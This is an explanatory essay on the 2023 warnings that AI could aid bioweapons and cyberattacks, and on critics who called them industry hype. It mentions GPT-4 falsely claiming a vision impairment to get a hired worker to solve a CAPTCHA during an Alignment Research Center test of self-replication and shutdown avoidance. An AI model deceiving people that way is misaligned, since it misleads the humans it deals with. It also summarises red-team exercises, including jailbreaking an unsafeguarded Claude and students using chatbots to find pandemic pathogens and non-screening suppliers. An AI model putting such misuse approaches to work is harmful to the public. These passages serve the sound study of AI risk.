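# The charge that AI weapons warnings were hype serving the leading labs

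## What did the weapons warnings of 2023 say, and who issued them?

In 2023 several AI companies, along with governments and policy researchers, warned that people could use AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or to mount serious cyberattacks. The warnings mainly concerned large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from enormous quantities of text and can as a result answer questions, hold a conversation and write computer code. OpenAI had released one to the public as ChatGPT in November 2022. Only a few firms could build the most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models. These leading labs were chiefly OpenAI (with its partner Microsoft), Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

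Some scholars, advocates and journalists distrusted the warnings, arguing that talk of AI-made plagues exaggerated what the technology could do, encouraged rules that would suit the leading companies, and drew attention from damage AI was already doing. Both sides have continued to raise the subject. Fortune (2026) reported in June on another letter to Congress about safeguards against bioweapons.

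### Three worries under one name

"AI risk" in 2023 covered at least three separate worries, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

In weapons misuse, someone uses AI to do deliberate harm. The question is how much further that person gets with a chatbot than with a search engine and textbooks, a difference specialists call uplift. With loss of control, the fear is that an AI system itself acts against the intentions of the people who run it and they cannot stop it, even if no user means harm. Claims that AI could end humanity can rest on either fear, and people who made such claims in 2023 often did not say which they meant.

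Harms already occurring are a separate matter because they require no forecast. They include software that treats people worse because of their race or sex, surveillance, and the poorly paid work of cleaning up what chatbots produce. At a hearing in July 2023, Senator Josh Hawley submitted a newspaper article about the toll on the people who cleaned up ChatGPT's output. The article appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

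Evidence for one AI risk does little to support another. If a chatbot shortens a novice's research into toxins, it remains open whether any system would resist being switched off, and a proven case of biased software bears on neither question. Yet the same Senate hearing shows how easily the three risks merged. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, combined loss of control with bioweapons when he described the image that gripped people in Connecticut, a device "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating", perhaps creating "pandemic-grade viruses". Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who testified, was more careful, telling the senators that severe harm could come intentionally, from malicious people using AI, or unintentionally, from a system whose strategies depart from human values. *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI* (Aguirre, 2023), a short statement issued that day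 by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, listed discrimination and disinformation alongside misuse, misalignment and existential risk.

### From the GPT-4 system card to the White House

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most advanced model, with a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and what the developer has done about them. The card is an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and touches on all three worries. More than 50 outside experts had tested the model, many of them as "red teamers", who attack a system on purpose to find its faults.

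The card's claims about weapons are fairly modest. Red teamers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 cut their research time, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to find public but hard-to-find information and explain it to non-experts, so people without scientific training stood to gain the most. It also wrote that access to GPT-4 was "an insufficient condition for proliferation", since a weapon-maker still needs materials and laboratory equipment. The model's answers were often vague, impractical or wrong, and long multi-step answers were worse than short ones. Red teamers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. OpenAI did not say how many questions or testers the search engine comparison involved, so the figure of several hours is closer to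 an anecdote than a measurement. The red team also did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model to make a weapon.

The cyber findings were weaker still. GPT-4 could draft convincing phishing emails and explain some flaws in short pieces of code, but it did poorly at turning those flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, which tested whether the model could escape human control by copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. It could not, although in one trial it claimed to have a vision impairment to get a hired worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The GPT-4 System Card also says that the model continued to reinforce stereotypes, and that some versions hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote.

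OpenAI also conceded that its way of finding testers probably favoured the risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms", and that most of those testers had ties to English-speaking, Western countries.

Warnings also came from outside the companies. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the US military, had raised similar concerns with the Senate on 8 March. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) write in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, a few weeks after the system card came out, the journal *Science* reported on an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Undergraduates there asked chatbots how to obtain a virus that could start a pandemic. Within an hour they had four candidate pathogens, an outline of how to make them from synthetic DNA, and the names of suppliers judged unlikely to screen orders.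 Lentzos and colleagues, who are sceptical of the whole alarm, say the press coverage that followed brought the idea to senior policymakers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee on 16 May. He said very little about weapons, though people often remember the occasion as a dire warning. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) names them only once, in a list of topics that red teamers had examined. The official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows that he first answered a question about his biggest nightmare by talking about jobs. After another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", without specifying the kind of harm. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he mentioned a model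 that could help create "novel biological agents", but he did so only when Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on which capabilities should trigger regulation, and he listed it after a model that could manipulate people's beliefs. He also proposed blocking models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", as quoted by SecurityWeek, but that is a concern about loss of control. Near the end, Blumenthal remarked that the hearing had not dealt with national security at all.

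Altman's main proposal was a licensing regime, under which a company would need government permission to build or release models above some threshold of capability. He said, in a remark preserved in *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*, that he did not mean it for what models could do at the time. (Two years later, Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported, he told senators that prior government approval would be "disastrous".)

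The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the extinction statement on 30 May. Its single sentence said the world should treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), also in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories, among them Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. The statement mentions pandemics and nuclear war only as comparisons, with no claim that AI would help anyone cause either. It also does not explain how AI might kill everyone. These omissions are presumably part of why so many people could sign it.

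On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The companies promised to test their systems before release for risks that explicitly included biological and cyber dangers. Reuters mentioned the commitments briefly a few days later, singling out the promise to watermark AI-generated content. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

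### Amodei's testimony of 25 July

The fullest weapons warning of the year came four days after the White House announcement, when Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, appeared before the same Senate subcommittee with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Anthropic had launched its model Claude 2 that month, and Hawley put Google's stake in the company at about a tenth. Amodei himself raised the question of why anyone would build something so dangerous. He answered that the benefits would be profound, that an American withdrawal would hand the technology to adversaries, and that the best protections against powerful AI often require powerful AI.

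In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted AI risks by when he expected them. The short-term risks, from current or imminent systems, were bias, privacy breaches, copyright disputes, factual errors and misinformation. The medium-term risks were two to three years away, when AI might become good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, above all in biology. The long-term risks came from systems autonomous enough to become hard to control, and at the extreme included a threat to humanity as a whole. He had signed the extinction statement and thought these long-term risks "at least potentially real", but too abstract for lawmakers to address directly. He asked the senators to concentrate on the medium-term risks, which he said in his spoken remarks showed "an alarming combination of imminence and severity". The three periods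 correspond roughly to present harms, weapons misuse and loss of control, so he was in effect asking the senators to put weapons misuse first.

His evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. He explained that some steps in making a biological weapon depend on knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks" and requires specialised expertise, and that the scarcity of this knowledge helps protect the public. He reported that the models of the time could supply some of it, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces, which would greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

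The extrapolation rested on a rule of thumb about computing. Amodei measured the power of an AI system roughly by multiplying the number of chips that train it, their speed and the efficiency of the training methods. He said the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling about every year. Together, these figures imply growth of about 6-fold to 20-fold a year, which compounds to about 30-fold over two years at the slow end and 8,000-fold over three years at the fast end. That is a reason to expect much better models, but Amodei gave no public figure for how many of the missing steps a model fills in for each tenfold increase. The link between more computing and a usable weapon was a judgement by people who had seen the test results.

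Nobody else could check that judgement, because Amodei withheld the results. He described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail", offered senators a private briefing, and said that the officials and research institutes Anthropic had already briefed all found the results disquieting. There is a decent reason for this, since a list of the steps at which a chatbot helps would itself be useful to an attacker. But the public got a conclusion without the questions, the scores or any comparison with a search engine. OpenAI's system card, though thin, had at least described a comparison. Amodei's account therefore gave listeners grounds for worry only if they already trusted Anthropic and didn't suspect a sales pitch.

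The forecast also lost some of its qualifications on the way to the public. In his written testimony, Amodei said the substantial risk would arise "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", but he left that condition out when he spoke. The Reuters report (Bartz, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*) then quoted him as saying that current tools could fill in some of the steps, but left out "incompletely and unreliably". It did add that he thought AI was not yet capable of helping to build a weapon. The missing condition affects how the prediction can be judged. Anthropic said it had already trained its models to refuse dangerous biology requests and had built systems to detect users who tried, so a few years without an attack would not refute the written version. The claim to test is that models of mid-2025 to mid-2026 could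 supply the missing expertise with their safeguards off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose systems that give detailed instructions for obtaining pathogens and help to troubleshoot laboratory errors, though how close that comes to "all the missing pieces" is contested.

Amodei made three proposals. First, the United States should secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to chips to the finished models on company servers, and developers should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards to prevent theft. Second, new models should have to pass safety tests both during training and before release. The tests would give priority to misuse in biology, cyber and radiological materials, and could also cover bias, privacy, child safety and a model's capacity to escape control. He accepted that such standards might slow AI development substantially,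 and that this might be necessary. Third, because the science of testing was "in its infancy", government should fund research on measurement, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology overseeing the process. He argued that the proposals worked together, since control of the supply chain would give America enough of a lead to impose strict rules at home, and better measurement would make those rules meaningful.

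Senators of both parties took up the biological warning. Hawley, however, spent his opening remarks on the power of a few large companies, and his first questions were about who owned Anthropic.

### Governments take up the theme

By autumn the weapons warning had moved from company testimony into official documents. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October, covered civil rights, workers and privacy, among other subjects, but it defined the models of greatest concern partly by whether they could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or enable powerful cyberattacks. Lentzos and colleagues note that it also launched an inquiry into how AI might aid people plotting to develop bioweapons.

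Two days later the British government opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had warned beforehand that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. In their declaration, the attending governments warned of potentially catastrophic harm and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also named loss of control, so more than two dozen governments had now signed on to the same combination of worries that Blumenthal had expressed in July.

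### The critics

The people who objected to these warnings had mostly been studying AI's effects for years, and several had worked at the companies concerned. Among the best known of these present-harms critics, who held that policy should deal first with harms already occurring, were Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; Timnit Gebru, who founded the independent Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google; Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru; and Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who helped to organise staff protests there and co-founded the AI Now Institute in New York. In late 2020 Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and others wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which argued that ever larger language models consumed too much energy, absorbed the prejudices of their training text, and strung words together without understanding,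 in a way that readers easily mistake for thought. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. She left that December; she said she had been fired, and Google said she had resigned. Google fired Mitchell two months later, citing breaches of its code of conduct and security policies. When industry executives came to Washington in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers, these critics remembered what had happened to colleagues who raised dangers that reflected badly on the industry. On the day of the extinction statement Bender, whom Goudarzi quotes, compared the signatories to a Scooby-Doo villain, who wears a monster costume to keep people from looking at what he is really doing. The critics did have some part in the discussion in Washington, and Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, lists Mitchell among the witnesses before the same Senate subcommittee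 in September 2024.

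## What exactly did the critics charge?

Critics charged that the warnings exaggerated what AI could do, served the companies issuing them, and drew attention away from harms already occurring. The third charge is the distraction thesis. Bender's Scooby-Doo joke contains all three, since the monster is fake, the man in the costume has something to gain, and nobody watches what he is doing while they run away from him.

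Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. A company can profit from an accurate warning, as a locksmith profits from accurate reports of burglaries. A company can also exaggerate the dangers of its product and suffer for it, if a frightened government bans the product. And a warning, whether accurate or exaggerated, may or may not distract legislators from biased software, depending on how many issues they can handle at once. So a critic who shows that OpenAI gained from the alarm has not yet shown that the alarm was false.

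The claims also require different evidence. To find out whether a warning is inflated, researchers have to test what people can do with the models. To find out whom it served, they have to look at the rules that followed and at who could afford to obey them. To measure distraction, they have to count bills, grants, hearings and column inches. Hardly anyone had done any of this in 2023, and critics writing that year mostly argued from plausibility.

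### Two letters and the replies to them

Most of the criticism responded to either the extinction statement of 30 May or an open letter that the Future of Life Institute had published in late March. The letter, signed by Bengio and Elon Musk among others, called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It posed four questions, none of them about weapons. They concerned machine-made propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and the loss of control of civilisation.

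Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, replied within days in a statement that Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023), published on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text, and so to trust ChatGPT's answers too readily and blame the machine for harms that its builders should answer for. They said the letter had left out exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They attributed the omission to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in what we do now. They also blamed the profit motive for the race to build larger models and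 described many academics as financially beholden to Silicon Valley, but they did not accuse the signatories of hoping to profit from the letter. The statement does not mention weapons.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more detailed case in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post on their blog AI Snake Oil. They paired each of the letter's worries with a related harm that was already hurting people. In response to the worry about deliberate propaganda, they pointed to careless reliance on chatbots, citing the news site CNET, which had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41. In response to the worry about the end of all jobs, they cited the workers who were paid less than two dollars an hour to filter toxic content for ChatGPT. They granted that long-term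 risks deserved thought, but complained that such worries had "sucked up the oxygen". They also wrote that the letter "plays right into the hands of the companies it seeks to regulate" because it portrays those companies as makers of otherworldly tools.

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about cybersecurity, they feared that outsiders would hijack AI assistants to leak personal data, shut systems down or spread worms. The weapons warnings instead concerned attackers who use AI as a tool. Their post mentions nuclear weapons only as a poor analogy for AI, since language models are far cheaper to build and much harder to contain.

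The extinction statement drew a second wave of criticism. On the day it appeared, the philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI developer Jeremy Howard and Narayanan published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). They argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives who signed the statement should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments. If the danger instead depends on a scientific advance that nobody can predict, they argued, more urgent risks should come first.

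Three days later the Atlantic ran the article that did most to make the public remember the charge, Wong (2023). It is often cited as "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy" and also circulated as *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*. Bender told Wong that extinction talk "makes the product seem more powerful". Whittaker called it a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that hijacks attention from the problems regulation needs to solve, and said that GPT-4 was "just more data and parameters", not a fundamental change. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, thought extinction talk distracted people from "tractable areas" where work could start at once. Wong added that a collapse of civilisation would hurt the privileged too, which makes it harder to ignore than harms that fall mainly on marginalised people.

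Wong did not examine any claim about weapons. A "pandemic-inducing virus" turns up in his article only as a measure of how mighty the executives make their product sound. Bengio told him that catastrophe could come from rogue systems or from AI "in the hands of a human", and Wong left the second possibility there. (His later reporting has a different tone. The summary line of Wong (2025), *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, describes the industry's apocalyptic voices as "more panicked—and harder to dismiss".)

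The journal *Nature* endorsed the charge in an editorial in June. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes the editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024) in order to attack it. According to Price, the editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and likened the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand". They also wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". These passages are about existential risk and do not mention weapons.

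Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, made all three claims in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which the magazine printed in February 2024 as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". They also argued that too many AI papers come from corporate laboratories or industry-funded academics and report results that outsiders cannot reproduce. OpenAI, for example, claimed that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data, but no one could check because the company would not describe those data.

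### Motive and effect

Critics made a stronger and a weaker version of the claim that the warnings served the companies, and often shifted between the two. The stronger version was an accusation about motive. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, made it in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, calling the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports a similar accusation from 2024 by Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist, who said that technology leaders with money at stake know that fear of far-off calamities can eclipse present harms. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff told Popular Science, "They mean well. Most of them," although he too thought the industry was bluffing.

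Narayanan took both positions within a few months. In a tweet reproduced in Techdirt's *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking*, he called the long-term concerns valid but said people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them to divert attention. In his article with Lazar and Howard, he focused mostly on effects. They argued that the executives who signed were the people best placed to use AI to accumulate power, and that the rules those executives proposed would cement that power. This could be true even if all the executives sincerely feared rogue AI.

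The evidence about motive was thin on both sides. A few days after his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if the EU's rules were too strict, then tweeted that it had no plans to leave. Bender took this to mean that sensible regulation threatened the business model. It suggests that Altman preferred some rules to others, but it is little evidence of whether he believed his own warnings. Wong notes that Altman had written about the danger before OpenAI existed, when he had no product to advertise. Bender replied by asking why anyone who believed in the danger would still be building the technology. Amodei gave the Senate an answer to that question in July, and his answer could be convenient for him without being a lie.

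Effects are easier to investigate, but the critics disagreed about what they were. *Nature*'s editors thought fear weakened the case for regulation. Lazar and his co-authors expected it to produce regulation that would entrench the leading labs. Politico's reporters took up that question that autumn by tracing who paid for AI advisers in Congress. Narayanan and Kapoor thought fear gave companies an excuse for secrecy, since a company that fears malicious users has a respectable reason to restrict access to its models. Wong suggested that a firm that has begged for regulation can say so when something goes wrong, as he thought tobacco and oil companies had done.

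Some of these charges are hard to reconcile, because a company can't easily use the same fear both to escape regulation and to obtain rules that burden its competitors. Whittaker offered a way to do so when she told Wong that the calls for a new AI agency were "an attempt at regulatory sabotage". In her account, the companies would help shape the agency and then weaken it, so that its rules looked strong but did little. This explanation is coherent, but it is a prediction about an agency that did not exist.

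### What a speaker's interest does to a warning

None of this determines whether the warnings were true. Even New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, an unfriendly account of the subculture that produced much of the worry about AI, concedes that an obsessive background does not make people wrong, though it does warrant some scepticism.

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10% chance that chatbots will soon help novices make dangerous pathogens. An adviser with nothing at stake would raise the alarm 80% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. When this adviser raises it, the senator should move to about 47%. Now suppose a company that profits from alarm would raise it 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. The company's warning should move the senator to only about 13%. The numbers are invented,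 but they show the general pattern. Self-interest can strip a warning of nearly all its weight. It cannot push the senator below the 10% he started with, unless companies are keener to announce false dangers than real ones. (That is less absurd than it sounds, since a firm with a truly dangerous product has reasons to keep quiet.)

When a warning comes from someone who stands to gain from it, the senator should ask for evidence whose value does not depend on who supplies it, either a test with a comparison group that outsiders can repeat or a judgement from specialists whom the company does not pay. Hanna and Bender did not aim their complaint about corporate science at weapons, but it has real force here, because Amodei had asked Congress to act on a study whose questions and scores he withheld.

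The same discount for self-interest applies to people who said the fear was overblown. Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Marc Andreessen all argued in 2023 that alarm about AI suited the leading labs, but they wanted fewer restrictions and were not motivated by concern about bias or surveillance. Ng taught and invested in AI. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave its models away for others to run and stood to lose if governments licensed the release of models. Andreessen, a venture capitalist with money in AI start-ups, opened an essay for his firm a16z by saying that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it". These men and the critics focused on present harms were both suspicious of OpenAI but wanted nearly opposite things done about it. The present-harms critics wanted the companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products' output, and Andreessen was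 hardly an ally in that.

### Criti-hype

Many of these critics relied on an idea that LeCun (2023) had already praised in February 2023, when he recommended an "excellent paper" by Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. Two years earlier, Vinsel had coined "criti-hype" for a habit he saw in critics of technology. As Horning explains it in *The postman always rings twice*, such critics take the extravagant claims of developers and executives at face value and so end up promoting them. If an advertiser claims that a product can control minds, and a critic protests that it must not be allowed to, readers of both come away believing that it can. Vinsel took his examples from academia. According to UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype*, they included Shoshana Zuboff, well known for her attack on "surveillance capitalism", who in this view often repeated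 marketers' boasts uncritically.

Narayanan and Kapoor's post on AI Snake Oil called the pause letter hype, and in that case the word fits. Although the letter was meant to restrain OpenAI, it repeated the company's account of its own product. It said that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and cited OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 as support. That paper relied heavily on exams designed for people, such as the bar exam, which reveal little about how useful a model is at work.

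Calling something criti-hype presupposes that the original claim was inflated, which someone still has to show. The term also fits outsiders who repeat a company's claims better than it fits the company itself. Amodei did not take his biology findings from anyone's advertising, so if he overstated them, that was ordinary hype.

### From extinction to weapons

The best-known critical texts of 2023 were aimed mostly at warnings about extinction and about machines with minds of their own. This was partly because the pause letter, the extinction statement and the *Nature* editorial all came before Amodei's testimony of 25 July. But OpenAI had published its red team's weapons findings in March, and none of these critics discussed them.

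The critics also worried about weapons. Whittaker left Google in 2019, pushed out partly, according to Fast Company, for organising employees against a Pentagon contract to build machine vision for military drones. She was concerned about weapons that a government had ordered from a large company. In the warnings of 2023, the danger came from a lone novice or a terrorist, with the government and the company protecting the public.

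Of the writers sympathetic to the present-harms side, Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, and Nathan Sanders came closest to confronting the weapons warnings. The New York Times first published their essay, which appeared on Schneier on Security as *AI Risks* in October 2023. They divided the people talking about AI into doomsayers, reformers and "warriors". Among the warriors they described a narrative with "a post-9/11 ring", in which terrorists, criminals and psychopaths get hold of technologies of mass destruction. They wrote that some who told it had genuine security concerns, and others had "a simple motivation: money". They argued that rules against criminals and terrorists would be expensive to obey and would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups. They added that oversight and limits on profit are usually easier to avoid for technology critical to national defense.

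Schneier and Sanders discuss who benefits from the weapons story. They don't judge whether it is accurate, and they never dispute that AI could help a terrorist. The biological weapons specialists who did examine the story's accuracy, such as Lentzos and her colleagues in 2024, were mostly different people publishing in different places.

| Text | Main target | Warnings inflated? | Warnings serve the companies? | Warnings distract? | Weapons misuse? |
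|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR, March 2023 | Pause letter | Yes | Implied | Yes | Absent |
| AI Snake Oil, March 2023 | Pause letter | Yes | Yes, as an effect | Yes | Absent, though it covers attacks on AI products |
| Lazar and colleagues, May 2023 | Extinction statement | Doubts the urgency | Yes, as an effect | Yes | Calls misuse by people likelier than rogue AI |
| Wong, June 2023 | Extinction statement | Yes | Yes, with doubts about motive | Yes | One remark by Bengio |
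| *Nature* editorial, June 2023, in Price's quotations | Existential risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Absent |
| Schneier on Security, October 2023 | All factions | Of extinction, not of weapons | Yes, motive and effect | Yes | Yes, without testing the claim |
| Scientific American, February 2024 | Extinction statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by implication |

The last row reads "only by implication" because the critics applied an argument about extinction to weapons without defending that step. In the voluntary commitments of July 2023, companies promised to test for biological and cyber risks by name. Hanna and Bender mocked the commitments as "toothless" and as "hinting at theoretical apocalyptic threats". With the second phrase, they treated a claim about what a criminal might do with a chatbot as a claim about machines rising up, but the reasons they gave apply only to the latter.

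Several of the critics' best arguments are weaker when applied to AI weapons rather than extinction. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's dilemma depends on the danger being either imminent enough to justify closing the data centres or so remote that it awaits an unforeseeable advance. Amodei claimed something in between, a serious danger in two or three years from steady improvement. In their article against the extinction statement, the three critics had already briefly conceded that misuse should be taken seriously. Whatever one fears from a rogue AI, they wrote, will be "far more likely at a much earlier stage" from a "rogue human" with AI's help.

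The objection that language models understand nothing also matters less, because a model can provide a laboratory protocol without understanding it. Understanding might affect whether the model can find the mistake in a failed experiment, but that is a narrower question, and people can test it. DAIR's worry that talk of digital minds shifts blame from builders to machines does not directly apply to misuse warnings, in which a person is still at fault. Such warnings might, however, shift blame from the builder to the customer.

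Other arguments apply unchanged to weapons warnings. A company can more easily defend keeping its models closed if they might help a poisoner, and closing them also keeps them from competitors. In the spring of 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor denied that language models would unleash a flood of propaganda, because spreading lies had always been harder than writing them. Sceptics about bioweapons later reasoned in the same way that a lack of instructions may not be what stops people, if the materials and hands-on skill are harder to get. OpenAI had similarly conceded that access to GPT-4 was not enough for proliferation. In both cases, the argument holds only as long as the hard part stays hard and AI does not help with it.

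### Price's reply to *Nature*

The most careful philosophical answer to the critics comes from Price, who argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it needs to be before one starts to take it seriously. His slogan for this is "Big bang, low bar", and his main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts of the shuttle's boosters, warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials were appalled at the suggested delay, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had been aiming for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000, while its own engineers put the figure nearer one in 100.

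Price suggests holding AI to the standard of commercial aviation. With roughly 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is about one in ten million flights, which he treats as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatens the species. The burden of proof therefore falls more heavily on people who want to set the danger aside. They must be almost certain that it is negligible, and *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have had the expertise for that. He also asks why anyone should have to choose between present and future harms. Brauner and Chan asked the same question that August in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time*.

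This argument succeeds against the demand to stop talking about doomsday. An editor who suspects a company's motives has not estimated the probability of disaster, and without an estimate has no grounds for calling the danger too small to discuss. Price also anticipates the objection that, by his rule, anyone could demand our attention by describing a large enough catastrophe, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. He replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny", and cites a 2021 survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Worry about AI is common on that site, so the survey shows what concerned people believe. An editor who already doubted their judgement would not be persuaded by it.

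The principle supports the weapons warnings less than it supports the extinction warnings. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. For an engineered pathogen that would kill a million, the same expected toll requires a probability of about one in 1,250, which is 8,000 times as high. That threshold is still low, and a company could meet it with fairly modest evidence, but it would need some. People could attempt biological attacks before chatbots existed, so the relevant probability is only the additional chance that AI creates.

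In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and the historian Matthew Connelly (2023) gave the possible use of language models to develop weapons of mass destruction as an example of a *near-term* threat, one that people notice only if they follow the latest developments. This example undercuts the editors' division between tomorrow's doomsday and today's risks. Price and Connelly supported it with a single magazine article about weapons experts who had tried to make GPT-4 misbehave, and the example is missing from Price's later version.

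Price's rule also settles less than it seems to, because considering a risk takes little effort, while a licensing regime imposes large burdens. Lazar and his co-authors warn that the proposed rules would concentrate power in a few firms. That harm would also be large and lasting, so by Price's own reasoning it needs only a modest probability to deserve attention, just as the bioweapon risk does.

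The *Challenger* comparison is weakest on the critics' main concern, the motives of the people giving the warning. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had predicted "a catastrophe of the highest order", was credible partly because he was telling his employer and its customer something neither wanted to hear. NASA's officials could also have examined the data on how the seals behaved in the cold for themselves. Price advises institutions to filter out attacks on the motives of people who raise alarms, "unless it bears on the credibility of the advice". That exception plainly applies when the head of a company warns about the company's own product and proposes rules for it.

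## Did the bioweapon warnings overstate what AI could do?

Some of the warnings did overstate what AI could do. In November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". In *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, Matsakis (2023) compared such remarks with the available evidence and found too little to show that chatbots added to the risk of bioterrorism beyond what a search engine already allowed. Nobody had yet published a controlled test of whether they did.

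Amodei's forecast to the Senate was more careful than Harris's remark and is harder to judge. Judging it fairly requires separating three claims that people often confuse: that models know more biology than they used to, that novices can do more with their help, and that someone has used them in an attack. A model could pass every virology exam without making a beginner any better at lab work, and beginners could improve for years without any of them hurting anyone.

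### The evidence in 2023

The study behind Amodei's testimony was a red-teaming exercise that Anthropic ran with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which Anthropic published the day after he testified, gave more detail. Experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning a version of its Claude model that lacked the monitoring on the public one. They also learned to "jailbreak" it, or get it to answer despite its training to refuse. The model rarely gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level in most of the areas they studied, but it often did in others. Larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet. It called the effect "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and worried that the danger could become real in two to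 three years.

In the same post, Anthropic said it still wanted to run an experiment measuring how much a model speeds people up compared with a search engine. Its statement about attackers who had only the internet was therefore an expert judgement rather than a measurement.

Most of what the public knows about the method comes from *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), which he gave to a Senate forum that December. He said his team had written several dozen questions about the gaps in knowledge that stand between an attacker and a weapon, and had asked each one at least ten times because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The models got nearly all of them right at least sometimes, and some critical ones right nearly always. One team member, who had done postdoctoral research on a virus capable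 of causing a pandemic, found that the models could solve common laboratory problems at a postdoc's level. A model that is right three times in ten can be useful to an expert, who recognises the good answer, but may confuse a beginner.

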